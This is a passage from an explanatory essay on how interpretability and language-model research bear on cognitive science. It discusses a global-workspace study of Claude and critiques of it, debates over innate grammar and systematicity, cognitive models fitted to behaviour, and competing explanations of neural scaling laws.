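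The J-space also differs from the workspace in the theory, which predicts special workspace neurons. The J-space has no units of its own, and its directions share units with other directions, as in superposition. Dehaene and Naccache think this matters for neuroscience but not for whether a machine can have a workspace, and they note hints that the prefrontal cortex also uses overlapping codes.

The brain's workspace also depends on loops that keep activity going, while a transformer passes each token through its layers once. For short computations, successive layers might do the same job as those loops. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at later layers. For longer computations, the model has to write out intermediate steps and read them back, whereas a person can keep thinking silently for as long as they like.

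### Tests from the clinic and the laboratory

Dehaene and Naccache also proposed giving Claude the tests that researchers use on people, including patients who can't speak. One tests exclusion, which means deliberately not giving the answer that comes to mind. Anthropic gave Claude a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it to name either the country described or a different one. Removing "France" from the early part of the J-space hardly affected Claude's ability to name the country, but when asked for a different one, Claude failed to avoid France about five times as often. Removing it from the late part made Claude less likely to say "France" under either instruction. The early part therefore seems to help hold back an obvious answer, as the prefrontal cortex does in people.

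Another test concerns learning across a gap in time. People can unconsciously learn that a tone predicts a puff of air if the two overlap, but apparently not if a second or two separates them. In the version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last, so a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying number of other words in between. Preliminary results suggest that suppressing the J-space impairs Claude only when other words separate the two.

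The local-global test has not yet been run. After hearing several sequences of four identical tones followed by a different one, a conscious listener comes to expect the different tone. Five identical tones are then surprising, even though each tone repeats the one before. The brain can register a break in simple repetition during sleep or coma, but noticing a break in the overall pattern seems to require consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache also want to know whether the J-space represents how confident the model is and where its knowledge ends. For a stricter test of ignition, they suggest showing a model images at gradually increasing contrast.

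### Whether the search builds in the answer

The lens identifies directions that influence the model's output, so changing them unsurprisingly changes the output, as Gurnee and colleagues accept. *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* reports a broader complaint from the neuroscientist Erik Hoel. He argues that the result is trivial because the researchers dropped most of the theory's requirements and kept those that naturally accompany reportability.

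Anthropic also published *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI. They raise a similar concern about broadcast. A method that selects directions for their average effect on later text will tend to find directions that also have large effects inside the network.

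The objection is strong against the results on reporting and also weakens those on wiring. It weakens the spider experiment less, because the number changed even though the model said neither "spider" nor "ant". The method also didn't guarantee that swapping "Spanish" for "French" would change "Hola" to "Bonjour" but leave the model writing in Spanish, though some separation was likely because the lens favours the name of the language over whatever makes the model write in it. The case would be stronger with a double dissociation, in which changing the rest of the model's representation of Spanish made it continue in French but still name the language as Spanish.

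Researchers could also run a fairer test by first looking, without reference to words, for directions that many unrelated tasks use, and only then checking whether the model can report them. The experiment that built its directions without the lens partly does this, but it still used the lens to divide them. Neuroscientists face the same difficulty whenever they use people's reports to decide which trials were conscious. In 2021 Claire Sergent and colleagues described an all-or-none split in brain activity that did not depend on report, and researchers might be able to find something similar in a model.

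Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims that people can confuse when they use the word "workspace". The weakest is that some representations are available for report and reasoning, and they think the evidence for it is strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, in which current contents influence what enters next. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because nobody has yet explained how representations enter the J-space. Those useful for arithmetic and those useful for fiction, for example, might be accessible for separate reasons. The strongest claim is that the stream connects specialised modules, as the original theory requires, and Gurnee and colleagues agree that they have not shown this.

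Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, offers a simpler explanation of the results. A model that answers a two-step question in one pass must store the result of the first step somewhere, and a consistent direction for each concept lets many parts of the network use that result. Nanda is convinced that Claude has such a working memory but has no strong view on whether it resembles a global workspace. His position seems sensible for now, because the experiments on hidden steps directly support a working memory, while the comparison with the brain depends on results, such as ignition, that have other explanations.

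### Replications on open models

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using 25 texts to build the lens. They reproduced the results on translation and on recognising misspelt words. Silent concentration worked moderately well, and swaps had a weak effect on what the model reported. The division into early, middle and late layers was less clear than in Claude.

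The experiments on hidden steps, which provide the most important evidence, did not replicate well. On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so the apparent effect of the concept may have come from its similarity to the answer. The arithmetic and poetry experiments failed. Nanda thinks the questions may have been too easy, the model too weak or the replication faulty. Until someone replicates these experiments on another strong model, the evidence for hidden steps in the J-space comes mainly from Claude.

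Smaller efforts mainly show that the lens is easy to build. *JLence* rebuilt it from the published description for four small Qwen and Gemma models on a single Mac. *J-Space* tried the spider question on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. In the lens's readings, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens did not show "spider" until after layer 26.

Hoel also objects that the logit lens already finds much of the same structure and that Gurnee and colleagues drew the boundaries of the workspace layers after the fact. They concede both points. The overlap is reassuring, since it makes the structure less likely to be an artefact of one method. The boundaries are a more serious problem, because whether a reading counts as a thought or a planned output depends on where the workspace ends.

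The lens is also still changing, so estimates of how much the J-space contains may change too. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version that discards the noisiest positions before averaging and finds intermediate steps more reliably.

### What follows about experience

Dehaene and Naccache hold that a system with a workspace that also monitors itself would be conscious in the only sense that matters. They think Claude has many of the ingredients, but note that it has no body, no lasting memory of its conversations and little activity of its own between inputs. Someone who is sure that Claude has no experiences could instead treat it as a counterexample to their theory.

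Butlin and colleagues consider the study the most significant evidence of consciousness that interpretability has found in language models, yet they remain very uncertain whether these models have phenomenal consciousness. Their main reason is that researchers developed the theory to explain why some states in a human brain are conscious and others are not, so it can leave out anything that both kinds of state share. For instance, both occur in living cells, in a body that the brain has to keep alive. If experience depends on one of these shared conditions, a language model could have a workspace without experiencing anything.

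Claude's own descriptions of its experience don't resolve this. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed part of the J-space and asked Claude to narrate its stream of consciousness, it still wrote fluently, but in a detached, mechanical way. It did the same when asked to describe how a person feels on opening a letter from someone they haven't heard from in years. The J-space evidently helps Claude write about experience, whether or not the experience is supposed to be its own.

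## Trained networks as evidence about human thought

A network can be evidence about people even if it works quite differently from a brain. If it learns something from ordinary text, a person might be able to learn it from similar experience. If a theory implies that networks can't do something and a network does it, the theory needs revising. Researchers can also fit a network to people's choices or to brain recordings and look inside it for patterns they had missed. These uses differ in how closely the network must resemble a person, and people arguing about language models often confuse them.

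### The argument against innate grammar

English-speaking children learn to turn "The man will leave" into "Will the man leave?" They could do this by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front, or by moving the one that belongs to the main clause. The two rules give different results for "The man who did read the book will leave". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Did the man who read the book will leave?", while moving the main-clause auxiliary gives "Will the man who did read the book leave?" By about age five, children consistently follow the main-clause rule. Yet *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that less than 0.1% of the sentences adults say to children would show which rule is right.

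Chomsky concluded from cases like this that children are born with constraints, specific to language, on which grammars they will consider. He called these constraints Universal Grammar, and linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, used language models to challenge it. The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published their article with 25 commentaries and a reply. Their argument goes roughly like this:

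1. Any finite set of sentences fits many grammars, so every learner needs an inductive bias, a preference for some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well.
2. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition assumed that this bias had to be a strict limit on the available grammars, because a less restricted learner would memorise its data or generalise badly.
3. Large networks are flexible enough to memorise their training data, yet they generalise well, apparently because training favours simple solutions.
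4. So a learner can acquire grammar without a strict limit of the kind Chomsky proposed.

This doesn't show that nothing is innate. Futrell and Mahowald think children may well have innate biases, even ones specific to language, but that these could be mild preferences. Universal Grammar would then be one hypothesis among several and no longer a logical necessity.

The third step needs evidence that models learn grammar rather than only imitate familiar word sequences. Futrell and Mahowald cite an experiment in which researchers trained networks on English-like text where every verb came directly after its subject. The networks still preferred "The key to the cabinets is" to "The key to the cabinets are". A rule that matched each verb to the nearest noun would have fitted the training text perfectly, but it would have produced "are" in this sentence.

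Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues call language models useless for linguistics in *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025). They argue that models analyse strings of words using vast amounts of data, while the human mind builds hierarchical structures from very little. Futrell and Mahowald reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that children also receive a stream of sound without sentence diagrams, so learning from strings doesn't prevent a system from learning hierarchy. That seems right, but it doesn't address the objection about the amount of data.

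Another commentary concerns "impossible" languages, whose rules no human language seems to use, such as negating a sentence by inserting a word after the third word. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (Bowers and Mitchell, 2025) argues that models often learn these as easily as real languages, and that the ones that are harder for them are more complex or random. Futrell and Mahowald answer that in a 2024 study they co-wrote, every impossible variant was harder to learn than English. They add that people in a 2003 experiment learned an impossible version of Italian about as well as the real one. Even if Bowers and Mitchell are right, a system that can learn too many languages would still show that strict limits are unnecessary for learning English, though it would be a poor model of a child.

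### Aliens who learn from text

In *Are Language Models Models?*, Resnik (2026) imagines two aliens who land on Earth, read nearly everything ever written, and become superb conversationalists within a year. The aliens let scientists probe their brains freely. Resnik asks why anyone would expect to find the same mechanisms there as in a human brain, and thinks researchers mistakenly expect this of language models because the models are so impressive.

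Futrell and Mahowald have reason to expect some similarity, because the more constraints a problem imposes, the fewer ways there are to solve it. Two systems that solve the same hard problem will therefore probably solve it in similar ways. Resnik replies that sharks and dolphins face similar problems in catching prey, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Language also consists of several distinct problems, which makes a single shared solution less likely. Medical researchers choose animals more carefully, studying influenza in ferrets because they already know that ferrets' lungs resemble ours in the relevant ways.

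Futrell and Mahowald think language models are worth studying even if they are alien to us. They compare this to dolphin scientists studying sharks, who would learn, among other things, which parts of the dolphins' own method aren't necessary for hunting. This is a good defence of studying language models, but in making it Futrell and Mahowald give up the claim that the models' mechanisms match ours. Resnik's ferret example sets a reasonable standard for anyone who wants to make that claim.

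The argument about learning doesn't depend on the aliens having the same mechanisms as humans. If they learned English grammar from text alone, and they have nothing like Universal Grammar, then the text must contain enough information for some learner without it. But they read far more than any child hears, so their success would not show that a child's experience is enough to learn grammar without Universal Grammar.

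### Training on a child's share of words

Estimates of how many words a child hears by age five range from about 6 million to 60 million. A model trained on five trillion words receives 100,000 times as many as a child who hears 50 million. To make the comparison fairer, the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, limits language models' training data to 10 million or 100 million words.

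Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) reviewed the results in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*. On a standard test with pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the best model chose the grammatical sentence 81% of the time after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, compared with about 90% for people. But only about a tenth of that model's training text was speech to children, and most of the models in the review were trained on the same text several times.

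Yang and colleagues tested the constructions that linguists actually use to argue for innate grammar. Besides questions, these include "islands", parts of a sentence that a question word can't come from, as in "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" Binding concerns who a word like "herself" refers to. The last is the contraction "wanna", which English speakers don't use in "Who do you want to laugh?" The researchers assembled text resembling what children hear and removed the sentences that directly demonstrate the right rules. They trained transformers on it, along with a much simpler program that only counts sequences of up to five words. Guessing would score 50%:

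| Construction | Word counter, 10 million words | Transformer, 10 million words | Transformer, 50 million words | GPT-2, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 61% | 56% | 54% | 79% |
| Islands | 58% | 68% | 72% | 95% |
| Binding | 45% | 53% | 65% | 78% |
| "Wanna" | 77% | 78% | 85% | 44% |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that transformers beat chance on all four constructions with only 10 million words and no direct evidence. Two of these results are less impressive because the word counter, which can't represent the structure of a long sentence, did better than the transformer on questions and about as well on "wanna". More data didn't help with questions. The results for islands and binding are better evidence that a network can learn such rules indirectly, but children of five or six do much better than 65% on binding.

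Children learn more efficiently than transformers, but innate grammar may not be the reason. Yang and colleagues tried giving transformers a head start, for example by training them on nested brackets first or by guiding their attention with the grammatical structure of each sentence. These changes improved the transformers' grammar in general but did not reliably help with the four constructions.

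Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, looked inside a BabyLM network trained on 100 million words. In both "What did the student read?" and "This book, the student read", the object has moved to the front. They transferred the network's internal signal for a moved phrase between these two kinds of sentence and found signs of a shared mechanism, though it varied with the words used. The mechanism also took far more input to develop than children need, since children seem to handle such sentences at around 18 months. Desai and Nair conclude that children need biases specific to language. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that children have some advantage the network lacks.

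One such advantage is that children see what people are talking about. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on transcripts of recordings from cameras that young children wore at home. A small GPT-2 scored an average of 55% on grammar when trained on one family's transcripts, and 67% when trained on all 20 families' transcripts (2.8 million tokens). It stayed at chance (50%) on questions about everyday physical and social situations. A toddler who watches someone drop a cup learns what happens to it, which may never appear in the transcript.

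Bazin and colleagues conclude that current models neither refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument nor show that innate grammar is necessary. A network that learned these rules from a child's experience would show that the experience is enough to learn them. Even many failures would be much weaker evidence, because they might only mean that nobody had tried the right network.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

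Networks also bear on an older dispute about whether thought consists of operations on symbols. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, a property they called systematicity. A symbolic theory explains it easily. If the thought has the form loves(John, Mary), the symbols for John and Mary can swap places, and any process that works on one arrangement will work on the other.

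Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network could just as easily learn to represent only one of the two thoughts. So even if a particular network happened to represent both, the fact that minds are networks would not explain why people can always represent both. Someone could build a network with separate parts and roles, but it would then implement a symbol system, and the symbolic theory would still provide the explanation.

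Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, reply that modern networks combine familiar parts in new ways about as well as people do when both are judged by the same standards. For example, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that did not appear in its training data. Networks make mistakes, but people are not perfectly systematic either, and are more likely to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is believable. Networks trained on many small tasks, so that they learn how to learn, can reproduce human errors better than purely symbolic models.

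Griffiths and colleagues conclude that these abilities no longer show that the mind works with symbols internally. They would keep symbols at Marr's computational level, to describe the problems people solve, and look to networks for the algorithms people use to solve them. After all, networks learn from language and computer code, which have symbolic structure.

This answers the claim that networks can't be systematic, but only partly answers the demand to explain why human thought is systematic. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that new architectures alone did not solve the problem, and that networks can fail to generalise systematically even from perfectly systematic training data. The explanation would therefore have to come largely from training, and Fodor and Pylyshyn could ask why every normal person gets the right training. We also can't tell from behaviour whether a successful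 network has replaced symbols or implemented them.

### Variables inside language models

Interpretability researchers can look for the parts and roles directly. Suppose a model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To say where Alice lives, it must keep track of which country goes with which person. In 2023 Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed that language models do this by adding the same kind of tag to both members of a pair:

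Alice + tag 1, France + tag 1
Bob + tag 2, Thailand + tag 2

In a transformer, each tag is a direction in activation space, and the model can treat the person's tag and the country's tag as matching even when their directions differ. The hypothesis predicts that swapping only the countries' tags will make the model place Alice in Bangkok. Feng and Steinhardt found that it usually did, so the tag works much like a variable in a computer program, in that it records a connection independently of what it connects.

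In 2025 a group that included Taylor Webb, a co-author of *Whither symbols*, found something similar for rules that a model learns from its prompt. The group gave the model made-up sequences with a pattern such as ABA, in which the last item repeats the first. Some attention heads in early layers turned the items into something like the roles "A" and "B". Later heads predicted the next role, and others then retrieved the item that filled it. The heads in the middle step resemble induction heads, which continue repeated text, but they work on roles instead of particular words.

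These results give Fodor and Pylyshyn some support, since parts of these networks do look like implementations of symbolic operations. But nobody built the operations in, and they are less clean than those in a computer program. Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues reported in 2025 that models track pairs partly by their order in the text, that this becomes unreliable in the middle of long lists, and that the models then rely more on other cues, such as the words themselves. A theory of human thought could borrow this kind of imperfect variable, which might explain why people also lose track of who did what in a long list. None of these experiments tests whether people track pairs the same way.

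### Opening very small networks

Networks can also help psychologists to find strategies that nobody thought of. In a typical experiment, an animal repeatedly chooses between two options, and the one that pays off more often changes from time to time. The classical model keeps a value V for each option and updates it after each outcome r (1 for a reward and 0 for none):

V_new = V + α(r − V)

In a model with a learning rate α of 0.3, a reward raises a value of 0.5 by 0.15 but a value of 0.9 by only 0.03. When the model fits badly, psychologists usually add another term by hand, such as a tendency to repeat the last choice, and their expectations influence what they add.

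In 2025, Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar fitted recurrent networks, which update an internal state after every trial, to the choices of individual animals and people in six such tasks. Networks with only one to four units often predicted held-out choices better than the classical models, and about as well as much larger networks.

These networks are useful because they are small. With one unit, the network's entire memory is a single number, so researchers can plot how much each outcome changes that number from every starting point. The classical model's plot is a straight line with a slope of −α. The fitted networks often produced curves, so their learning rate depended on the current state. The tendency to repeat a choice also varied with the state. Psychologists can write such patterns into an ordinary equation and test it, which they couldn't easily do with a network of a thousand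 units.

Another 2025 method, DUNL (deconvolutional unrolled neural learning), applies a similar idea to brain recordings. Bahareh Tolooshams and colleagues designed it to separate overlapping responses in neurons, such as dopamine neurons that react both to an event and to how good it is. These two reactions come in such quick succession that averaging over a fixed period blends them. DUNL describes a neuron's activity as a sum of a few response shapes, each starting at a particular moment and scaled by some amount. It finds the amounts by sparse coding, with each layer carrying out one step of the search. Its weights are the response shapes, so researchers can read them directly.

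This method separated the two dopamine signals on single trials. However, researchers must choose in advance how many shapes to look for, and a neat split into two parts does not prove that the neuron computes two things.

### When a good fit is not a theory

In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues took the opposite approach to Ji-An's tiny networks and started from a large language model. They built Centaur by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than specialised cognitive models in nearly every experiment, and often did well when the researchers changed the story or structure of a task.

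Critics doubted that this made Centaur a model of human cognition. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people manage about seven, and that it could give reaction times of one millisecond. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions from some tasks or replaced them with misleading ones, and in some cases Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the cognitive models did. It may have been relying on patterns in the earlier choices, since people tend to repeat themselves whatever the task.

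The memory result weakens the case that Centaur works like a mind, but it matters less if Centaur is only used to estimate how predictable people are. Binz and colleagues also used it this way when they looked for choices that Centaur predicted and a simpler model missed, then revised the simpler model until it predicted about as well as Centaur. Here the simpler model is the theory, and Centaur helped show where it was incomplete.

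Researchers who study reading have the same problem with surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

Surprisal theory holds that words with higher surprisal are harder to process. Surprisal measures how improbable a word is, so a word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits. Many researchers now take these probabilities from language models. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, object that a good correlation with reading times doesn't explain how people read.

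The researchers compared three models of similar size on 3,085 sentences that people had completed. The final probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia-160M closely matched, with a correlation of 0.92. But when the researchers used the logit lens to read predictions at earlier layers, Pythia's approached their final values gradually, while GPT-2's changed sharply at the end. Some of this difference may come from the lens, which can be unreliable in early layers. Even so, if two models fit people's responses equally well but reach their predictions through different intermediate steps, they can't both be accurate models of the steps in human thought.

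A defender could reply that surprisal theory was only meant to describe the computational level, which is compatible with many algorithms. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues give an example that is harder to defend this way. A popular collection of reading times, cited by more than 120 papers, turned out to be misaligned by one word, so researchers had been getting good fits while matching each word's surprisal to its neighbour's reading time. Nobody noticed, perhaps partly because difficulty with one word often slows reading of the next, but a theory of how people process a word should be sensitive to which word it is. Nair and Phillips (2026), in *Across the Levels of Analysis*, similarly argue that explaining prediction in people takes more than probabilities from a machine.

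Any mechanism that researchers find in a network is therefore only a hypothesis about people until someone tests it on people. Futrell and Mahowald cite an example of how to do this. In 2021 Yair Lakretz and colleagues studied a recurrent network that had learned to make verbs agree with distant subjects, and traced the ability to a handful of units. These units could store only one distant subject at a time, so the mechanism should fail when one long dependency sits inside another, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty". While the units store "keys" for the verb "are", they cannot also store "man" for "holds", so "cabinets" is likely to mislead the network.

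The researchers then asked Italian speakers to spot agreement errors in sentences of this kind. As expected from the mechanism, people had particular trouble with the inner verb. But they still did better than chance on it, while the network did worse than chance. People may share the network's difficulty in storing two subjects, but they must have some way of coping with it that the network had not learned.

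## Whether one science could cover brains and networks

Lakretz and colleagues took a mechanism from a neural network, tested it in people, and found that it was partly right. A single science of brains and networks would have to do this routinely. People who hope for such a science may want shared methods, concepts or laws, and evidence that one of these is possible is often weak evidence that the others are.

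### Methods, concepts and laws

Sharing methods is the easiest. It succeeds if researchers can learn from a method's failures in one kind of system how it will fail in the other. By that standard it has largely succeeded already, since the same uncorrected tests falsely detected social perception in a dead salmon and opinions about films in an untrained network. But two fields can share methods and still be separate sciences, as medicine and agronomy are even though both use randomised trials.

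Sharing concepts is harder, because a term such as "working memory" would have to refer to the same kind of thing in a person and a transformer, using tests that either could fail. A discovery about it in one would also have to let researchers predict something new about the other. Anthropic's comparison of Claude's J-space with a global workspace is one attempt to share a concept. Marr's levels are another candidate, but they assume that both systems compute, and people still dispute whether brains do. In The Transmitter's *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?* (2026), two neuroscientists and a philosopher debate whether and how brains "compute" cognition. If they don't, Marr's question about which procedure a system follows may have no answer for a brain, though it has one for a network.

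A shared law would be a quantitative relation that holds in both kinds of system, and researchers would have to be able to measure the quantities in it separately from the result it predicts. Psychology has at least one candidate. In 1987 Roger Shepard proposed that the chance of treating a new thing like a familiar one falls exponentially with the distance d between them in a mental space:

generalisation = e^(−d)

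If a bird has learned to peck at one colour, it should peck 37% as often at a colour one unit away and 14% as often at a colour two units away. Shepard thought the law would hold for any creature that has to guess which things have the same consequences, whatever its brain is like.

### A power law of parts

The most ambitious recent proposal is also for a law. In 2026 Eric Michaud, who made the parity argument for treating interpretability like cognitive science, called for a "mathematical science of Mind". He suggests that what a mind or network computes can be divided into many parts, only a few of which are used for any one input. Some parts would be used constantly and most hardly ever. Their frequencies would follow a power law, which means that how often a part is used is proportional to its rank in frequency raised to some negative power.

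This would explain neural scaling laws. A language model's loss, its average prediction error, falls roughly as a power law when developers increase the size of the network or the amount of training text. Companies use this pattern to plan expensive training runs, but researchers haven't agreed on an explanation for it.

Suppose that every token needs exactly one part, and that the share of tokens that need the part ranked k is:

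p(k) = 1 / (k(k + 1))

Half of all tokens need the first part, a sixth need the second and a twelfth need the third. For large k this is very close to 1/k², a power law. Now suppose that a network learns the parts in order of frequency, and makes one unit of extra error whenever it lacks the part it needs. Each p(k) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so when we add up the shares of all the parts after the nth, nearly everything cancels:

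remaining loss = p(n + 1) + p(n + 2) + … = 1/(n + 1)

A network with 9 parts has a remaining loss of 0.1, one with 99 parts has 0.01, and one with 999 has 0.001. The loss follows a power law because the frequencies do. In general, if the frequencies are proportional to k^−(1+α), the remaining loss is roughly proportional to n^−α.

Michaud and colleagues introduced this mechanism in 2023 and called the parts "quanta". It can explain how a network acquires each ability suddenly while its total loss falls smoothly, because no single part contributes much to the total. It could also apply to people. If the frequencies come from the world and not from the architecture, someone who learns from the same world should need many of the same parts. Human thought would then also be a large collection of specialised skills, most of them rarely used, and a list of a network's parts might be a rough draft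 of a list of ours.

### Other ways to get the same curve

Michaud cites two results from 2026 that count against the proposal. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained small transformers on random walks. They built a graph by joining random pairs of about 8,000 points with about 50,000 links, then generated sequences by moving repeatedly from one point to a randomly chosen neighbour. The transformers had to predict the next point. Nothing in these data follows a power law, because all the points have roughly similar numbers of neighbours. Yet the loss fell as a power law in both network size and amount of data. When they fitted curves to the loss as the amount of data grew, the power law's mean squared error was about 24 times smaller than the best exponential's.

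Averaging away noise is enough to produce a power law. A program that learns the walk by counting how often each point follows each other point will also have an excess loss that shrinks in proportion to 1/D, where D is the amount of data.

Michaud could still be right about language despite the random walks. A power law of parts would still produce a power law of loss, and *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs of this in several artificial settings. But the random walks remove much of the evidence for the proposal, because its main attraction was explaining a curve that also has other explanations.

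The measured exponents also fit the simplest version poorly. Suppose the number of parts a network can hold is proportional to its size, and it has to encounter a part a fixed number of times to learn it. In the example above, learning ten times as many parts would take a network ten times as large but a hundred times as much text, because the last parts it learns are a hundred times rarer. Loss should therefore fall more slowly with data than with size. If the exponent for size is 0.35, the exponent for data should be 0.35/1.35, or about 0.26. When Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on ordinary text, the exponents averaged 0.35 for size and 0.51 for data. A more complicated account of how networks acquire parts might fit better.

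Such comparisons depend on how researchers fit the curves. Networks can't predict text perfectly, so their loss levels off above zero. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted data from Michaud's earlier paper and found that leaving out this floor, as that paper had done, changed the exponent of the loss by nearly a factor of two. In Michaud's theory, researchers can infer the exponent of the frequencies from the exponent of the loss, so an error in the loss exponent also makes the frequency exponent wrong.

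### How far back a model can look

Cagnetta and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't mention parts. They measured two properties of a collection of text. The first is the correlation between tokens n places apart, which shrinks roughly as n^−β. The second is the uncertainty about the next token given the n tokens before it, which falls toward a floor roughly as n^−γ.

In a sample of P tokens, random noise in the correlations is about P^−1/2, so a learner can detect a correlation only if it is larger than that. The furthest distance at which it can learn anything useful is therefore where the two are equal:

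n^−β = P^−1/2, so n = P^(1/(2β))

If the model quickly learns to use everything within this distance, the loss that remains above the floor comes from what lies beyond it:

remaining loss ∝ n^−γ = P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories that language models wrote, γ is about 0.325 and β about 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. Ten times as much text should let a model use context from 3.7 times as far back and should reduce its remaining loss by about 35%. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on both collections, and the loss fell at close to the predicted rates without any adjustment to the theory.

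That result is impressive, but it has two limitations. Counting every long context is infeasible, so the researchers estimated γ from the predictions of trained networks. This makes γ a little less independent of what it is used to predict, although several architectures gave similar values. The experiments also cover contexts of only a few tens of tokens, whereas the largest models train on trillions of tokens and can process more than 100,000 at once.

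The two explanations may be compatible. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives scaling laws from Zipf's law using an assumption much like Cagnetta and colleagues' assumption about γ. A power law of frequencies could therefore underlie the statistics that Cagnetta and colleagues measured. But the same paper concludes that such derivations probably can't account for the full variety of exponents researchers have found. Cagnetta and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which superposition alone produced power-law scaling.

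Because so many processes can produce the same curve, the way to test Michaud's proposal is to find the parts and count how often a network uses them. Michaud admits that this is impossible without an agreed way to find them. Even if researchers found every part, the exponent would depend on what they counted as one part. Suppose the parts have frequencies proportional to 1/k², and the kth part is divided into k equally common pieces. Each piece then has a frequency proportional to 1/k³, but about k²/2 pieces are at least as common, so the frequencies fall as rank^−1.5 instead of rank^−2. Sparse autoencoders split features in much this way as they get larger. Two researchers could therefore find power laws with different exponents in the same network.

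### Laws of training

Michaud also co-wrote a paper with a narrower aim. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) calls for a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of how training changes a network. The paper compares this theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Learning mechanics would predict broad statistics, such as how loss falls or how large the weights grow, and leave individual circuits to interpretability.

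Simon and colleagues think such a theory is within reach partly because researchers know everything that goes into training: the architecture, the data, the task and the rule that adjusts the weights. Everything is measurable, so the difficulty is that these ingredients interact in complex ways over many steps. They also point to simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly, and to networks of infinite width, which are easier to analyse than finite ones, much as a gas is easier to describe than its individual molecules.

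This research could succeed completely and we might still learn nothing about people from it. Nobody has a record of everything a person has experienced, neuroscientists don't agree on the brain's learning rule, and it is unclear what single task, if any, a brain is trained on. But Simon and colleagues hope that their principles will help explain biological intelligence, and they draw an analogy with flight. Engineers built aeroplanes largely by trial and error, the aeroplanes helped motivate a theory of aerodynamics, and the theory then explained how birds fly.

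The analogy works for flight because birds and aeroplanes push against the same air. For language, the equivalent might be the statistics of what people say and write, which any learner has to deal with. Because β and γ describe text rather than transformers, researchers could in principle measure them in speech to children and test whether children learn to use longer contexts at the rate the formula predicts. But Cagnetta and colleagues expect their formula to fail even for some artificial learners, such as networks with very few layers, because these can't quickly master the contexts within their reach. Children might resemble deep networks in this respect, or shallow ones, or neither.

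### One function, many mechanisms

Philosophers have long argued that many different mechanisms can perform the same function, an idea called multiple realisability. It gives a reason to doubt that laws about mechanisms will carry over between brains and networks. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam argued that a person and an octopus could both be in pain although their brains are very different, so pain can't be identical to any one type of brain state. The cash register, the schoolchild and Claude 3.5 Haiku all add in different ways. Systems that match at Marr's computational level may therefore differ at the levels below.

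Multiple realisability doesn't count against every shared law, though. Jerry Fodor pointed out in 1974 that economists have laws about money even though coins, banknotes and strings of shells have nothing physical in common. If such laws exist for minds, they should concern the problem a system solves and the environment it solves it in. Shepard's law is of this type. Cagnetta and colleagues' formula comes close, though it also depends on having the right kind of learner. Michaud's proposal is more vulnerable to the objection because it concerns the parts themselves, so it holds only if brains and networks divide up their work in similar ways.

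A defender of Michaud could reply that fewer mechanisms exist in practice than in principle. The Platonic representation hypothesis, that capable networks converge on similar representations, would support this reply if it also held for brains. Whether two mechanisms count as similar also depends on how much detail the description includes. Someone who estimates that 36 and 59 make "about 90-something" and then works out the last digit is doing roughly what Haiku does, though a neuron-by-neuron description would show no resemblance. But a vague enough description would make any two mechanisms seem similar, so the description has to be detailed enough to predict something, such as which sums the person will get wrong.

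### Building a mind without understanding it

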